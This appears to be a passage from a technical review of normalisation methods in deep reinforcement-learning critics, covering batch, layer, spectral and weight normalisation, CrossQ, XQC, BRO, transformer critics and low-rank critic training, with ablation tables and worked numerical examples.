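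The other ablations offer indirect evidence about HumanoidBench. On its 14 tasks, SimbaV2 scored 0.767 with a squared-error loss and 0.735 without reward scaling, while Simba scored 0.606. Neither the loss nor the reward scaling alone explains most of the difference, so the stricter normalisation is a plausible cause, unless each of those two components can make up for the absence of the other.

### Image input

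Most control experiments give the agent exact joint positions and speeds. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *V-Simba*, adapted the approach to agents that see only camera images. Normalising large images at every layer takes a lot of computation, so their network shrinks the image early and then uses convolutions that need little computation. It has layer normalisation throughout, a categorical critic and reward scaling. They found that ordinary weight decay was enough to control weight growth, and did not use projection. The network has 5.0 million parameters, compared with 7.2 million for the widely used DrQ-v2, and trains slightly faster. Across 29 tasks it matched or outperformed more complicated methods.

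The ablations, again with three runs per task, are less decisive:

| Removed from V-Simba | Mean over 29 tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.549 ± 0.060 |
| All normalisation layers | 0.492 ± 0.081 |
| Weight decay | 0.492 ± 0.080 |
| Input normalisation only | 0.502 ± 0.083 |
| Categorical critic | 0.504 ± 0.079 |
| Reward scaling | 0.519 ± 0.080 |
| Shortcut connections | 0.526 ± 0.081 |

All the intervals overlap, so the table does not show which parts matter most. Every removal lowered the mean, however, so the parts probably help on the whole. On the DeepMind Control tasks, removing only the input normalisation gave a lower mean (0.401) than removing all normalisation (0.442), which is hard to explain except as noise. Removing normalisation and removing weight decay caused equal losses, which fits the idea that the two work as a pair. Weight decay limits the weight growth that can leave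 normalised layers barely learning, while normalisation keeps the size of the features steady.

Kim and colleagues also measured dormant units, the average angle between features, the sizes of features, weights and gradients, and the sharpness of the loss, meaning its curvature in the steepest direction. They used a single task, in which a simulated dog must stand up. DrQ-v2 scored poorly on every measure. But another method, MR.Q, had fewer dormant units and more diverse features than V-Simba and still earned less reward. Kim and colleagues therefore call the measures "diagnostic rather than predictive", which agrees with the mixed evidence on collapse from Atari and simulated robots. Sharpness matched the order of the returns best.

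### Length is not the only thing that changes

A weight matrix with a fixed length can still stretch its input by very different amounts in different directions. Its singular values measure these amounts. A matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has the same total length, 1.41, as one with singular values 1.414 and 0.014, so normalise-and-project allows both. But gradients travel backwards through the same matrix, and the second one reduces any signal in its weaker direction to 1.4% of its size. If learning a new task depends on that direction, the layers before the matrix learn very slowly. SimbaV2's constraint does not prevent this either, because its weight vectors start at right angles to each other but could all turn the same way while keeping a length of 1.

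*SingularClip* argues that this growing imbalance is itself a cause of lost plasticity. In image classifiers trained on changing random labels, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value rose roughly exponentially in every layer except the last. To test whether the imbalance was the cause, the researchers started with networks whose weights had the same total length but different numbers of weak directions. Networks with more weak directions took longer to fit a set of handwritten digits. The researchers also prove a lower bound on learning time for a two-layer linear network with weights of fixed length. The bound grows with the logarithm of the ratio, which is a mild dependence, since raising the ratio from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the logarithm.

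Their remedy periodically computes the singular values of each weight matrix and clips them to the range from 1/c to c. With c = 4, the value they used for reinforcement learning, a singular value of 10 becomes 4 and one of 0.1 becomes 0.25. The result is the closest matrix to the original that has all its singular values in this range, so the network keeps much of what it has learned. In five series of changing classification tasks, the method outperformed normalise-and-project, resets and the other methods tested.

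In control tasks, the benefit of clipping depended on the number of updates per step. The tests used a soft actor-critic agent with layer normalisation and applied clipping every 200,000 steps. At one update per step, the agent did better without any intervention. At four and eight, clipping and resets both scaled better than the plain agent, and clipping scored higher than resets at every ratio. On a task where a humanoid must learn to stand, agents need about 400,000 steps to earn any reward, so an agent reset every 200,000 steps never earned any, while one with clipping did. Replacing the resets in BRO, a larger agent, with clipping improved its scores until about 800,000 steps, after which the two versions scored about the same.

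Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, aim for a stricter condition. A network has dynamical isometry if the singular values of every layer's input-output Jacobian are close to 1, so that small changes pass through each layer without being systematically stretched or shrunk. They argue from the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel, where the largest limits the stable learning rate and the smallest determines how quickly the slowest direction learns. If the eigenvalues are 10 and 0.1, the highest safe learning rate is about 0.1, and each step removes only about 1% of the error in the slower direction. Scaling up the whole kernel would not help, because the learning rate would have to fall by the same factor. An ideal kernel would therefore have equal eigenvalues.

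No finite network can achieve this for every set of inputs, so the researchers use isometry as a practical substitute. An isometric network can still be nonlinear. For example, an activation that sorts pairs of numbers, instead of setting negative ones to zero, preserves length, and networks built from it can approximate a broad class of functions. For ordinary networks, Rosseau and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the layers toward isometry, and apply it separately from Adam's adaptive step in an optimiser they call AdamO. They report that their methods matched or outperformed existing ones on continual-learning benchmarks, including some in reinforcement learning, and that the penalty can revive dormant ReLU units.

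A kernel with equal eigenvalues would also rule out gradient interference, and therefore the self-exciting loop. But an isometric network has such a kernel only when its inputs are nearly orthogonal. In the linear case that Rosseau and colleagues work out, the kernel reproduces the dot products of the inputs. Successive frames of a game are almost identical, so isometry would keep their features from growing but would leave them about as similar as the frames.

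## Batch normalisation and the mismatch between stored and new actions

Layer normalisation treats every example on its own, whereas batch normalisation compares examples with one another. For each unit, it takes the mean m and standard deviation s of the activations over a batch and replaces each activation h with

g (h − m) / s + b

where the network learns g and b. A critic's prediction for one state-action pair therefore depends on which other pairs are in the batch. To avoid this dependence after training, supervised networks also keep running statistics, which are moving averages of the means and variances of past batches, and use them when they make predictions.

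Batch normalisation works well in image recognition, where every batch comes from the same data, but for years it had a poor record in value learning. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) lists failures going back to 2016. Researchers then blamed noise in the batch statistics for destabilising DQN, but using the wrong statistics turned out to be a bigger problem.

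### Two sets of actions

A critic update evaluates two sets of state-action pairs. The current pairs come from memory, and their actions were chosen by older policies. The next states also come from memory, but the current policy chooses new actions for them. Bhatt, Argus and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *CrossNorm* that the states in the two sets have the same distribution but the actions do not.

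Suppose a unit's activation depends only on the action. It is 1 and 3 for two stored actions, and 7 and 9 for two new ones. The table shows three ways to normalise these activations, leaving out g and b.

| Statistics used | Stored actions | New actions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate batch statistics for each set | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Statistics of the stored actions for both | −1, 1 | 5, 7 |
| Joint statistics of all four | −1.26, −0.63 | 0.63, 1.26 |

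With separate statistics, the unit cannot distinguish the new actions from the stored ones, although they are far apart. Using the stored statistics for both keeps them apart, but the later layers then receive inputs of 5 and 7 after training only on inputs between −1 and 1. Joint statistics keep the two sets apart and within a normal range.

A target network adds another error. Its weights are a moving average of the critic's weights, and its running statistics are usually a moving average too, but averaged statistics do not match averaged weights. If a weight rises from 1 to 3 on an input with variance 1, the output variance rises from 1 to 9. Averaging the two equally gives a weight of 2 and a variance of 5, but a weight of 2 produces a variance of 4. The running statistics also come from stored actions, while the target network evaluates new ones.

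### One forward pass

CrossNorm puts both sets through the critic as a single batch, so each layer normalises them with the same mean and variance. The group tested it on DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an older actor-critic algorithm whose policy picks one fixed action in each state. With target networks, ordinary batch normalisation helped on the simulated robot Ant and layer normalisation helped on HalfCheetah, but neither helped consistently across the four tasks. Without a target network, CrossNorm improved performance on all four tasks, while plain DDPG learned none of them.

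Bhatt and colleagues also found that DDPG trained stably without a target network if the critic had layer normalisation. It learned faster at first, but performed worse on average than with a target network. PQN later relied on the same stabilising effect of layer normalisation.

CrossNorm did not consistently improve TD3, a stronger algorithm. Estimating the statistics from 2,048 examples instead of 256 helped, so imprecise statistics were part of the problem. A solution that needed less computation was to use running averages for both sets, with 99% of the weight in the mean given to the stored pairs because their distribution changes more slowly.

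To find out what prevented divergence, the group trained DDPG on a fixed set of a million Walker transitions. Subtracting the joint mean was enough, even without dividing by the standard deviation. The earlier one-weight example shows how subtracting the mean can prevent divergence. It diverged with features of 1 and 2, zero reward and γ = 0.9. Subtracting the joint mean of 1.5 turns the features into −0.5 and 0.5. The TD error becomes 0.95w, and each step multiplies the weight by 1 − 0.475η, so it shrinks to the correct value of zero.

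Subtracting only the current mean gives features of 0 and 1. The weight then never changes, so this choice is on the border between the weight shrinking and growing. The group also found it very close to the unstable region in Baird's counterexample, two variants of it, and a Walker critic in which only the last layer learned.

### CrossQ

*CrossQ* (Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues, 2024) applies the joint pass to soft actor-critic, removes the target network and widens the critic's layers from 256 to 2,048 units. The paper compares this method with REDQ and DroQ, which both make 20 updates per step. REDQ, from Chen's group, uses ten critics. DroQ replaces most of those critics with layer normalisation and dropout, which randomly switches off units.

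CrossQ made one update per step and, by the end of training, matched or outperformed both on six simulated robot tasks, each run ten times. Its lead was largest on the two humanoid tasks. It used 300,000 gradient steps while the others used 6 million, and training on Humanoid took 35 minutes, compared with 138 for REDQ. CrossQ's value estimates were generally more biased than REDQ's, so more accurate values do not explain its better returns.

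A version with 256 units remained competitive on four of the six tasks, so width was not essential. Training diverged without batch normalisation. Replacing it with layer normalisation kept training stable but slowed learning.

The group also tested whether the gain came from removing the target network. They used tanh activations because a ReLU critic without normalisation or a target network diverges. Removing the target network alone helped only slightly. Adding batch normalisation while keeping the target network led to complete failure on half the tasks, and making both changes gave the best results. Later experiments showed that batch normalisation can work with a target network if each forward pass uses suitable statistics, although these results had seemed to suggest otherwise.

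### Choosing the statistics for each step

In *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Wang, Sudun and colleagues (2025) varied the statistics separately for each use of the critic. Their main tests used DrQ-v2, which learns control from images and has a target network.

The choice mattered most during policy improvement, when the critic evaluated the policy's new actions. The table gives final returns out of a possible 1,000.

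| Task | Batch statistics | Running statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, hop | 77 | 279 |
| Quadruped, run | 117 | 642 |
| Quadruped, walk | 134 | 891 |

Normalising with batch statistics removes changes shared by all the policy's actions. In the numerical example, the activations shift from 1 and 3 to 7 and 9 but the normalised values stay at −1 and 1, so the policy can't learn from the critic whether the shift was an improvement. Normalising with running statistics instead preserves the shift.

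Larger batches barely helped, so noise does not explain the failure. Mixing stored pairs into the batch helped, and with one stored pair for every two new ones, batch statistics performed about as well as running statistics, or better. CrossQ had the same weakness, and its training often diverged when it updated the policy using batch statistics from new actions alone.

The results were less clear for computing targets, where batch statistics worked best on two tasks and running statistics that followed the critic worked best on the third. Running statistics that never changed failed. Wang and colleagues chose batch statistics for targets and running statistics for judging the policy. This version outperformed layer normalisation on most of eight control tasks and tolerated a wider range of learning rates.

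They also credit the noise in batch statistics with improving exploration, because a batch-normalised agent visited more of a maze than an unnormalised one. But batch normalisation also sped up learning, which may explain the difference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

### Why more updates made CrossQ unstable

Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025), in *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization*, tested whether CrossQ, which is efficient at one update per step, would improve further with extra updates. They used 25 tasks, 15 from the DeepMind Control Suite and 10 from MyoSuite, which simulates muscles. Raising the update-to-data ratio from 1 to 5 made CrossQ less stable when a dog had to stand and made little difference when the dog had to trot. CrossQ improved when a humanoid had to walk, but only enough to match plain soft actor-critic.

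The group considered biased values and growing weights as two possible explanations. To measure bias, they compared predictions with the discounted returns that followed, using the first 350 state-action pairs of each of five episodes. They focused on the standard deviation of the bias, because an error shared by every action does not change which action looks best. This standard deviation fluctuated widely in all agents. But on the standing task, it stayed small at a ratio of 5 even though CrossQ did not learn reliably, so the group concluded that bias was not the cause. *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025), a shorter paper by the same three researchers, had linked poor performance to exploding bias, but the fuller analysis does not support that link.

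The results for weight size were more consistent. The summed norms of the critic's weight matrices grew during training, and grew faster and further at a ratio of 5. In a revised version of the longer paper, Palenicek and colleagues also report that the effective learning rate fell and more units died as the weights grew.

Their remedy, weight normalisation, works like normalise-and-project. It rescales the weights of the critic's first two layers to length 1 after every update. Weight decay limits the output layer's weights, which set the scale of the values. They also restored the target network, passing stored and new pairs together through both the critic and its target copy.

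With these changes, performance improved as the ratio rose from 1 to 2 to 5. The shorter paper also tested a ratio of 10 on the 15 DeepMind tasks and found that performance continued to improve. At a ratio of 5, the method was competitive with BRO at 10, although it used no resets and had about 600,000 parameters to BRO's 5 million.

Removing weight normalisation at a ratio of 5 reduced performance the most, and on MyoSuite the agent often learned nothing useful. This supports the weight-growth explanation, because weight normalisation acts directly on the weights. Removing the target network made no significant difference on MyoSuite, but on the DeepMind tasks it hurt performance almost as much as removing weight normalisation did. CrossQ's success without a target network therefore did not extend to all harder tasks.

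### The curvature of the critic's loss

In *XQC*, Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2025) investigated why these components speed up learning by studying the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. Its condition number is the largest absolute eigenvalue divided by the smallest.

For example, the Hessian of the loss ½(100x² + y²) has eigenvalues 100 and 1, so its condition number is 100. Gradient descent diverges along x if the step size exceeds 0.02. At a step size of 0.01, x reaches zero in one step, but y shrinks by only 1% per step and takes about 460 steps to fall to 1% of its original value. If the eigenvalues were 10 and 1, y would fall that far in about 44 steps at a step size of 0.1. Adam reduces this problem by scaling the step for each weight separately, but does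 not remove it.

The group trained 12 kinds of critic on the dog-trotting task, with five runs each. The 12 kinds covered every combination of batch, layer or no normalisation, free or fixed-length weights, and a squared-error or categorical loss. The group then estimated the Hessian's eigenvalues at 20 points in each run.

Batch normalisation kept the eigenvalues in a moderate range, while critics with layer normalisation developed a few very large ones that grew during training. Condition numbers were at least ten times smaller with batch normalisation. Fixing the length of the weights and using a categorical loss each reduced them further, and combining all three gave the lowest condition number and the highest return.

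The choice of loss matters partly because it affects the size of the gradient. The gradient of squared error with respect to the prediction is as large as the error, so a target that is off by 1,000 produces a gradient of 1,000. The gradient of the categorical loss with respect to the network's output scores is the difference between two probability distributions, whose length cannot exceed √2. When the weights have fixed length, this bound also helps keep the effective learning rate steady. When the group switched to squared error, the gradients and the effective learning rate grew about tenfold during training.

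They also prove that the condition number has an upper bound under the categorical loss but not under squared error. The bound requires bounded curvature in the network and enough weight decay, which the actual algorithm does not use.

The link between condition number and return comes from one task, so it does not establish that better conditioning causes better learning. Conditioning also describes how easily a critic fits fixed targets, not whether bootstrapping is stable. In the earlier example with features 1 and 2, the loss has one weight, so its condition number is 1, yet the weight diverges.

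### XQC against larger networks

The algorithm XQC adds the three components to soft actor-critic. Its critic has four hidden layers of 512 units, each followed by batch normalisation and a ReLU, and predicts probabilities for 101 possible returns. The critic processes stored and new state-action pairs together in one forward pass.

On 55 control tasks with direct state input, XQC performed about as well on average as SimbaV2, with roughly 4.5 times fewer parameters and a fifth of the computation. It did better than DrQ-v2 on most of 15 image-based tasks, especially those with humanoids. XQC kept DrQ-v2's image encoder but used four hidden layers in the critic instead of two, so its three new components may not account for the whole gain.

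Across the 55 tasks, replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation reduced performance the most, followed by using squared error and then by letting the weights grow. Halving the learning rate for the layer-normalised version made it worse. However, Palenicek and colleagues had designed the rest of XQC around batch normalisation. SimbaV2 reached similar scores and had a low condition number without batch normalisation, so there are other ways to get a well-conditioned critic.

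### Batch or layer normalisation?

In Atari, the critic receives only the screen and outputs a value for every action, so stored and new actions cannot produce different inputs. Gallici's group still found that batch normalisation made PQN worse. In a 2026 comparison, Palenicek and colleagues attribute such failures to outdated running statistics.

They trained C51, a categorical version of DQN, on 26 games for 5 million frames, with three runs per game. The table gives interquartile mean scores relative to C51 without normalisation.

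| Statistics in the target network | Average over training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Running | 48% | 72% |
| Batch | 154% | 147% |

Making the running statistics follow recent batches more closely improved the scores steadily, as expected if outdated statistics were the cause.

Batch normalisation with batch statistics also outperformed layer normalisation, and its advantage grew with more updates. Layer-normalised C51 improved up to 2 updates per step and got worse above 4, while the batch-normalised version improved up to 8. Adding fixed-length weights and a falling learning rate to the batch-normalised version raised its average score at 8 updates per step to 11.5 times that of plain C51 at its usual 0.25 updates per step. These two additions also substantially improved the layer-normalised version, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

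In PQN, the difference was smaller. Using batch statistics both to choose actions and to compute targets solved the earlier problem. After 400 million frames, with ten runs per game, the human-normalised score was 4.59 with batch normalisation and 4.14 with layer normalisation. With a categorical loss, both reached about 4.67.

The evidence favours batch normalisation for online agents that learn from a replay memory, make many updates and use a carefully chosen source of statistics for each forward pass. However, most of this evidence comes from a single group of researchers who often publish together, and the advantage depends on the loss and the algorithm. For policy-gradient methods such as PPO, *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) describes the findings on batch normalisation as conflicting.

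Layer normalisation is the safer default when batches are small or their composition changes quickly. It also suits an agent acting in a single environment, where normalising with the statistics of a one-example batch would set every activation to zero. PQN avoids this problem by playing many games at once. For purely offline training, the direct evidence for layer normalisation is much stronger, since these studies of batch normalisation focus on online agents.

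### Do shared statistics separate successive features?

Batch normalisation with joint statistics removes whatever all the features in a batch have in common. This might reduce co-adaptation, but it can leave successive states alike even as it separates unrelated ones. Suppose one transition goes from features (10, 1) to (10, 1.1), and another from (10, −1) to (10, −1.1). Subtracting the joint mean, (10, 0), lowers the dot product within each transition from 101.1 to 1.1. It also lowers the cosine similarity between the two transitions' starting features from 0.98 to −1. Within each transition, however, the features still point the same way, with a cosine similarity of 1.

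These groups measured value bias, weight and gradient sizes, curvature and inactive units, but none appears to have measured dot products or cosine similarities between successive features. The closest evidence is the effective rank in the C51 experiments, which was higher with batch than with layer normalisation at 4 updates per step. A higher rank means that the features as a whole use more directions, but successive states could still have almost identical features.

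## Does normalisation matter more in larger networks?

Many successful normalised critics are also much larger than the critics of a few years ago. Most of the relevant studies did not vary size and normalisation separately, so they show that the two work well together, but not whether large networks need normalisation more than small ones do. There are theoretical reasons to expect that they do.

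### What the claim predicts

If normalisation matters more in larger networks, the gain from adding it must grow with size. Testing this takes at least four sets of runs: a small network and a large one, each with and without normalisation. The scores in this table are invented:

| Network | Without normalisation | With normalisation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Large | 20 | 80 | 60 |

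In this example, the gain from normalisation rises from 10 points to 60, so the claim is true. If the large network had instead scored 70 without normalisation, the gain would be 10 points at both sizes and the claim would be false, even though the large normalised network would still have the best score. Distinguishing these two cases requires testing the large unnormalised network. Testing the small normalised network is just as important, because it shows how much normalisation helps a small network.

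Apart from the learning rate, nothing else should differ between the runs. If only the normalised networks have shortcut connections, for example, the gain can be attributed only to normalisation and shortcuts together. Each network needs its own learning rate because a rate that suits a small network may be too high for a large one.

### Why size could increase the need

In a larger network, the weights can change in more ways that the training loss does not constrain. Suppose the data contain 1,000 transitions. To first order, matching their targets constrains the weights in at most 1,000 directions. This leaves at least 9,000 unconstrained directions in a network with 10,000 weights, and at least 999,000 in one with a million. Moving the weights in these directions does not change the predictions for the data, but it can change the values of unseen actions, which then enter the targets.

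Widening a network also makes its feature vectors longer. If each of d features has an average square of 1, the vector's average squared length is d. A gradient step on the output weights then multiplies the error at a fixed target by about 1 − ηd, where η is the step size. With η = 0.001, this factor is 0.74 for 256 features, so the error shrinks. For 2,048 features it is −1.05, so the error changes sign and grows by 5% per step. L2 normalisation removes this dependence on width, but layer normalisation does not, because it gives vectors a length of √d. A smaller step size would also solve the problem.

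In a deep network, the effects of the layers multiply. If each layer lengthens its input by 20%, two layers lengthen it by 44%, and sixteen make it more than 18 times as long.

A larger network may also fit wrong targets faster. In the earlier two-feature example, the error grows by 8% each time the network fits a frozen target completely and its weights are copied to the target network. If the network closes only a fifth of the gap to the target before each copy, the error grows by 1.6%. After 50 copies, the error has grown by a factor of about 47 with complete fitting and 2.2 with partial fitting. Faster fitting speeds up the divergence in this example but does not cause it.

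However, width can also help, because the curvature that makes nonlinear critics unstable shrinks as a network gets wider. The convergence theorem of Gallici et al. relies on this. Theory therefore does not settle whether wider networks need more normalisation.

### Spectral normalisation in deeper critics

The clearest evidence for the claim comes from depth. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, worked with an agent that learns control from camera images, and enlarged only the layers after the image encoder. The standard critic had two hidden layers. The larger one had four blocks of the kind found in transformers, each of which computes

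x + W₂ ReLU( W₁ norm(x) )

where norm is layer normalisation. Over 15 tasks with ten runs each, the larger network often performed worse, and sometimes catastrophically so.

The group suspected instability rather than overfitting. On one task where the larger network failed, they measured the critic's loss on the stored data. Overfitting should make this loss low, but it rose dramatically, and the network's gradients grew too. This counts against the idea that large critics fail because they fit wrong targets too quickly.

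The policy network learns by following the gradient of the critic's value with respect to the action. Each layer of the critic can stretch this gradient by up to the largest singular value of its weight matrix. If the largest singular value is 2 in every layer, two layers can stretch the gradient fourfold and eight layers 256-fold. Spectral normalisation divides each matrix by its largest singular value. Singular values of 3 and 0.5, for example, become 1 and 0.17, so a normalised layer of a plain ReLU network cannot stretch the gradient. Bjorck and colleagues did not normalise the first and last layers, so that the critic could still predict large values. The guarantee does not strictly cover their larger network, because a shortcut connection adds a block's output to its input, and the sum can stretch a signal even if the block alone cannot.

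The table gives mean returns, out of a possible 1,000, for DrQ-v2 on five tasks.

| Task | Two hidden layers | Larger network | Larger network with spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 967 | 107 | 975 |
| Walker, walk | 477 | 6 | 740 |
| Cart-pole, sparse reward | 1,000 | 11 | 1,000 |
| Hopper, stand | 404 | 3 | 797 |
| Reacher, easy | 756 | 77 | 802 |
| Average | 721 | 41 | 863 |

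The group did not add spectral normalisation to the two-layer network, so one of the four sets of runs is missing. But spectral normalisation must have helped the larger network more on these tasks, because the larger network gained 822 points, while the two-layer network already averaged 721 out of a maximum of 1000 and could have gained at most 279. It is less clear that depth was the reason, since the larger network also had shortcut connections and layer normalisation.

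A large network can be stable without benefiting from its size. Over the 15 tasks, the larger network with spectral normalisation scored on average 141 points higher than the two-layer agent did in the group's own runs, but only about 30 points higher than the scores that the agent's designers supplied.

The larger network failed even though it had layer normalisation. The normalisation fixed the size of each block's input, but W₂ was unconstrained, so a block could still add an arbitrarily large vector to x. In one task, the largest singular value of one of this network's weight matrices grew greatly during training.

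Spectral normalisation may also work by changing the size of the updates. *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives learning-rate schedules by moving the spectral norm from the network into Adam's update step, and these schedules recovered the performance of spectral normalisation. This effect resembles the hidden learning-rate decay under layer normalisation and does not depend on the network being large.

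### Sixty-four combinations of remedies

In *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader comparison, but varied the number of updates instead of the size of the network. They combined three kinds of remedy for the failures of soft actor-critic: adjusting how pessimistic the value estimates are, regularising the network, and protecting its plasticity. Each kind had four options, including no remedy, so the combinations gave 64 agents. They trained these agents on 14 tasks at 2 and 16 updates per step, with ten runs each.

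The benefit of normalisation depended heavily on the task. Layer normalisation was essential on the two tasks with a simulated dog, but did very poorly on MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a robot arm handles objects. Spectral normalisation worked better there, and its ranking rose from low at 2 updates per step to near the top at 16. Both kinds of normalisation reduced the overestimation of values more than methods designed for that purpose.

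These results make it harder to judge the effect of network size, because studies of large critics often rely on dog and humanoid tasks, where layer normalisation helps most. Normalisation can matter just as much in small networks. On the dog tasks, Hussing's group got very good results from critics with two hidden layers of 256 units after adding L2 normalisation.

Normalisation can also be essential in comparisons that do not vary network size. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines agents that learn a correction to an existing policy. On a peg-insertion task, a critic without normalisation failed almost entirely, whether the agent could make small or large corrections. Layer normalisation and hyperspherical normalisation both worked well, with little difference between them.

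### BRO and Simba

*Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing the claim. Its agent, BRO, adds several components to soft actor-critic, including weight decay, resets and a policy that explores actions with uncertain values. BRO's network, BroNet, has layer normalisation after every hidden linear layer and shortcut connections around pairs of layers. Because the normalisation comes last in each block, it limits the size of the vector that the block adds to its input, a limit that Bjorck's blocks lacked.

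The group compared BroNet with an ordinary ReLU network and with Bjorck's spectrally normalised design at several sizes, on ten tasks with ten runs each. The ordinary network got worse as it grew beyond a certain size. The two regularised networks improved with diminishing returns, and BroNet improved more. BRO reached more than 90% of the maximum score and did about as well with 5 million weights as with 26 million.

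The gap between BroNet and the ordinary network therefore widened at large sizes, as expected if normalisation matters more in larger networks. But BroNet has shortcut connections as well as layer normalisation, so Nauman's group also trained a five-layer network with layer normalisation and no shortcuts. Over the ten tasks, it performed about as well as BroNet, although the shortcuts helped on the dog task. Layer normalisation probably caused most of the gap, but this comparison used only one network size.

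On the dog tasks, the group also recorded what happened inside each critic:

| Critic used in BRO | Final return | Average predicted value | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BroNet | 764 | 58 | 0.38 |
| Spectrally normalised | 74 | 154 | 43,100 |
| Ordinary | 167 | 120,000 | 60 million |

Excluding soft actor-critic's bonus for randomness, the discounted return on these tasks cannot exceed 100, so the ordinary critic's value estimates were impossible. The agent with that critic still earned more than the agent with the spectrally normalised critic, whose estimates were much closer to the possible range. Avoiding extreme estimates was therefore not enough to learn these tasks.

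The architecture was not enough either. The best standard soft actor-critic agent that used it reached only about 25% of the maximum score.

BRO's other components mostly mattered less in larger networks. Small batches, optimistic exploration and predicting quantiles of the return (values that it exceeds with given probabilities) helped critics with 1 and 5 million weights but not those with 26 million. The largest critic without resets performed nearly as well as BRO with resets. The same kind of test could show whether normalisation matters more in larger networks, but the group did not remove layer normalisation.

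They also asked whether computation is better used for a larger network or for more updates. A critic with 26 million weights and one update per step did significantly better than a small one with 15 updates, and took a third of the time to train. However, performance levelled off at about 5 million weights.

Simba, from the same year, leaves the same ambiguity as BRO because it also combines normalisation with shortcut connections.

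### Attention collapse in transformer critics

A large critic can also fail even with layer normalisation. Dong and colleagues studied this problem in a transformer that treats every number in the state and action as a separate token, or unit of input. An additional token collects information for the value prediction. Each layer computes a query q and a key k for every token and compares each query with all the keys. It then converts each query's scores, q·k/√d, into attention weights that add up to 1, where d is the number of entries in q and in k.

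The group trained critics with 0.4, 1, 7 and 26 million weights on fixed datasets for 25 robot manipulation tasks, with three runs per task. As critic size increased, attention became concentrated almost entirely on a handful of tokens, and the predicted values began to change abruptly between similar inputs.

A natural measure of this collapse is entropy:

H = −Σ aⱼ ln aⱼ

where aⱼ is the attention weight of token j. With four tokens, equal weights of 0.25 give an entropy of 1.39, and weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. Entropy fell as the networks grew, and was near zero in the largest. The two groups of puzzle tasks had the mildest collapse, and on those the plain transformer improved slightly with size.

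The transformer already had layer normalisation before each attention and feedforward step. This fixes the size of the tokens but not the size of the matrices that turn them into queries and keys. If two tokens have attention scores of 1 and 0, their attention weights are 73% and 27%. Doubling both matrices multiplies the scores by four and changes the weights to 98% and 2%.

The group's method, Transformer Q-Learning (TQL), controls the entropy directly. It adds −αH to the loss for each layer, so training favours more even attention. A second term raises α when the entropy is below a target and lowers it when above. The token that predicts the value has its own α in every layer. Dong and colleagues start with a target of 80% of the maximum entropy (ln n for n tokens) and tune it for each group of tasks. With 46 tokens, the maximum is 3.83 and the initial target is 3.06.

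From the smallest network to the largest, performance improved by 43% with TQL but fell by an average of 10.6% with the other methods, which included ordinary and transformer critics. TQL's largest network succeeded in 40% of attempts across all tasks, compared with 34% for the next best method. On one group of tasks, two-layer and four-layer networks of the same total size did equally well, so total size seems to matter more than depth.

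The 43% may somewhat overstate the effect of size alone, because the group tuned the largest network's learning rate separately. TQL also adds markers that distinguish state tokens from action tokens. However, removing only the entropy control from the largest network substantially reduced its performance, so collapse is a likely cause of the plain transformer's failure.

Dong's group tried to prevent the collapse by adding layer normalisation of the queries and keys, a form of spectral normalisation, or a package of several techniques from large language models. All of these could raise the entropy and improve performance, but none did so consistently, and TQL generally did better. One reason may be that normalised scores can still vary widely. Each query and key in these networks has 32 entries, so layer normalisation gives each a length of √32 and limits the scores to between −5.7 and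 5.7, before any learned scaling. If one of 46 tokens has the highest possible score and the others score zero, that token still gets 86% of the attention.

TQL therefore shows that a normalised critic can fail as it grows, and that a change other than normalisation can fix this. It does not test whether normalisation helps large transformers more than small ones, because it used layer normalisation at every size.

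### Restricting what a large critic can learn

If excess freedom is the problem in large critics, limiting how the weights can change should help them more than small ones. Zhuang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, tested this. They freeze the large weight matrices at their random initial values W₀ and train only a correction, so that the layer uses

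W = W₀ + BA

where B and A are much smaller matrices. For a 4,096 × 1,024 matrix with a correction of rank 96, this means training about 490,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. In SimbaV2, whose weight vectors must have length 1, they rescale only the correction.

They compared this method with random pruning, which Guozheng Ma and colleagues proposed in 2025. Pruning sets most of the weights to zero before training and keeps them at zero. The table gives average returns over seven dog and humanoid tasks, with five runs per task.

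| Critic | All weights trained | Random pruning | Low-rank correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimbaV2, 4.6 million weights | 701 | 607 | 701 |
| SimbaV2, 34.8 million weights | 720 | 731 | 777 |
| BRC, 135.9 million weights | 625 | 713 | 755 |

The SimbaV2 results compare small and large critics, which is the kind of comparison needed to test whether normalisation matters more in larger networks. The low-rank correction gave no gain in the small critic but raised the large critic's score by 57 points. Pruning lowered the small critic's score by 94 points and raised the large critic's by 12. Three of the seven tasks account for about nine tenths of the low-rank gain, so that gain may not be general.

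BRC (Nauman et al., 2025) combines BroNet with a categorical critic. It differs from SimbaV2 in more than size, so comparing their rows does not isolate the effect of size. BRC's row does show that its very large critic did not make full use of its weights, even with layer normalisation, shortcut connections and a classification loss.

A toy experiment links the benefit to bootstrapping. Zhuang's group trained critics to evaluate a policy that always moves right on a chain of 15 states. Training all the weights gave the lowest error when the targets were the true values, but a rank-1 correction, the most restrictive possible, did best when the critic bootstrapped from 500 stored random moves. The two cases also used different data, so bootstrapping may not explain the whole difference.

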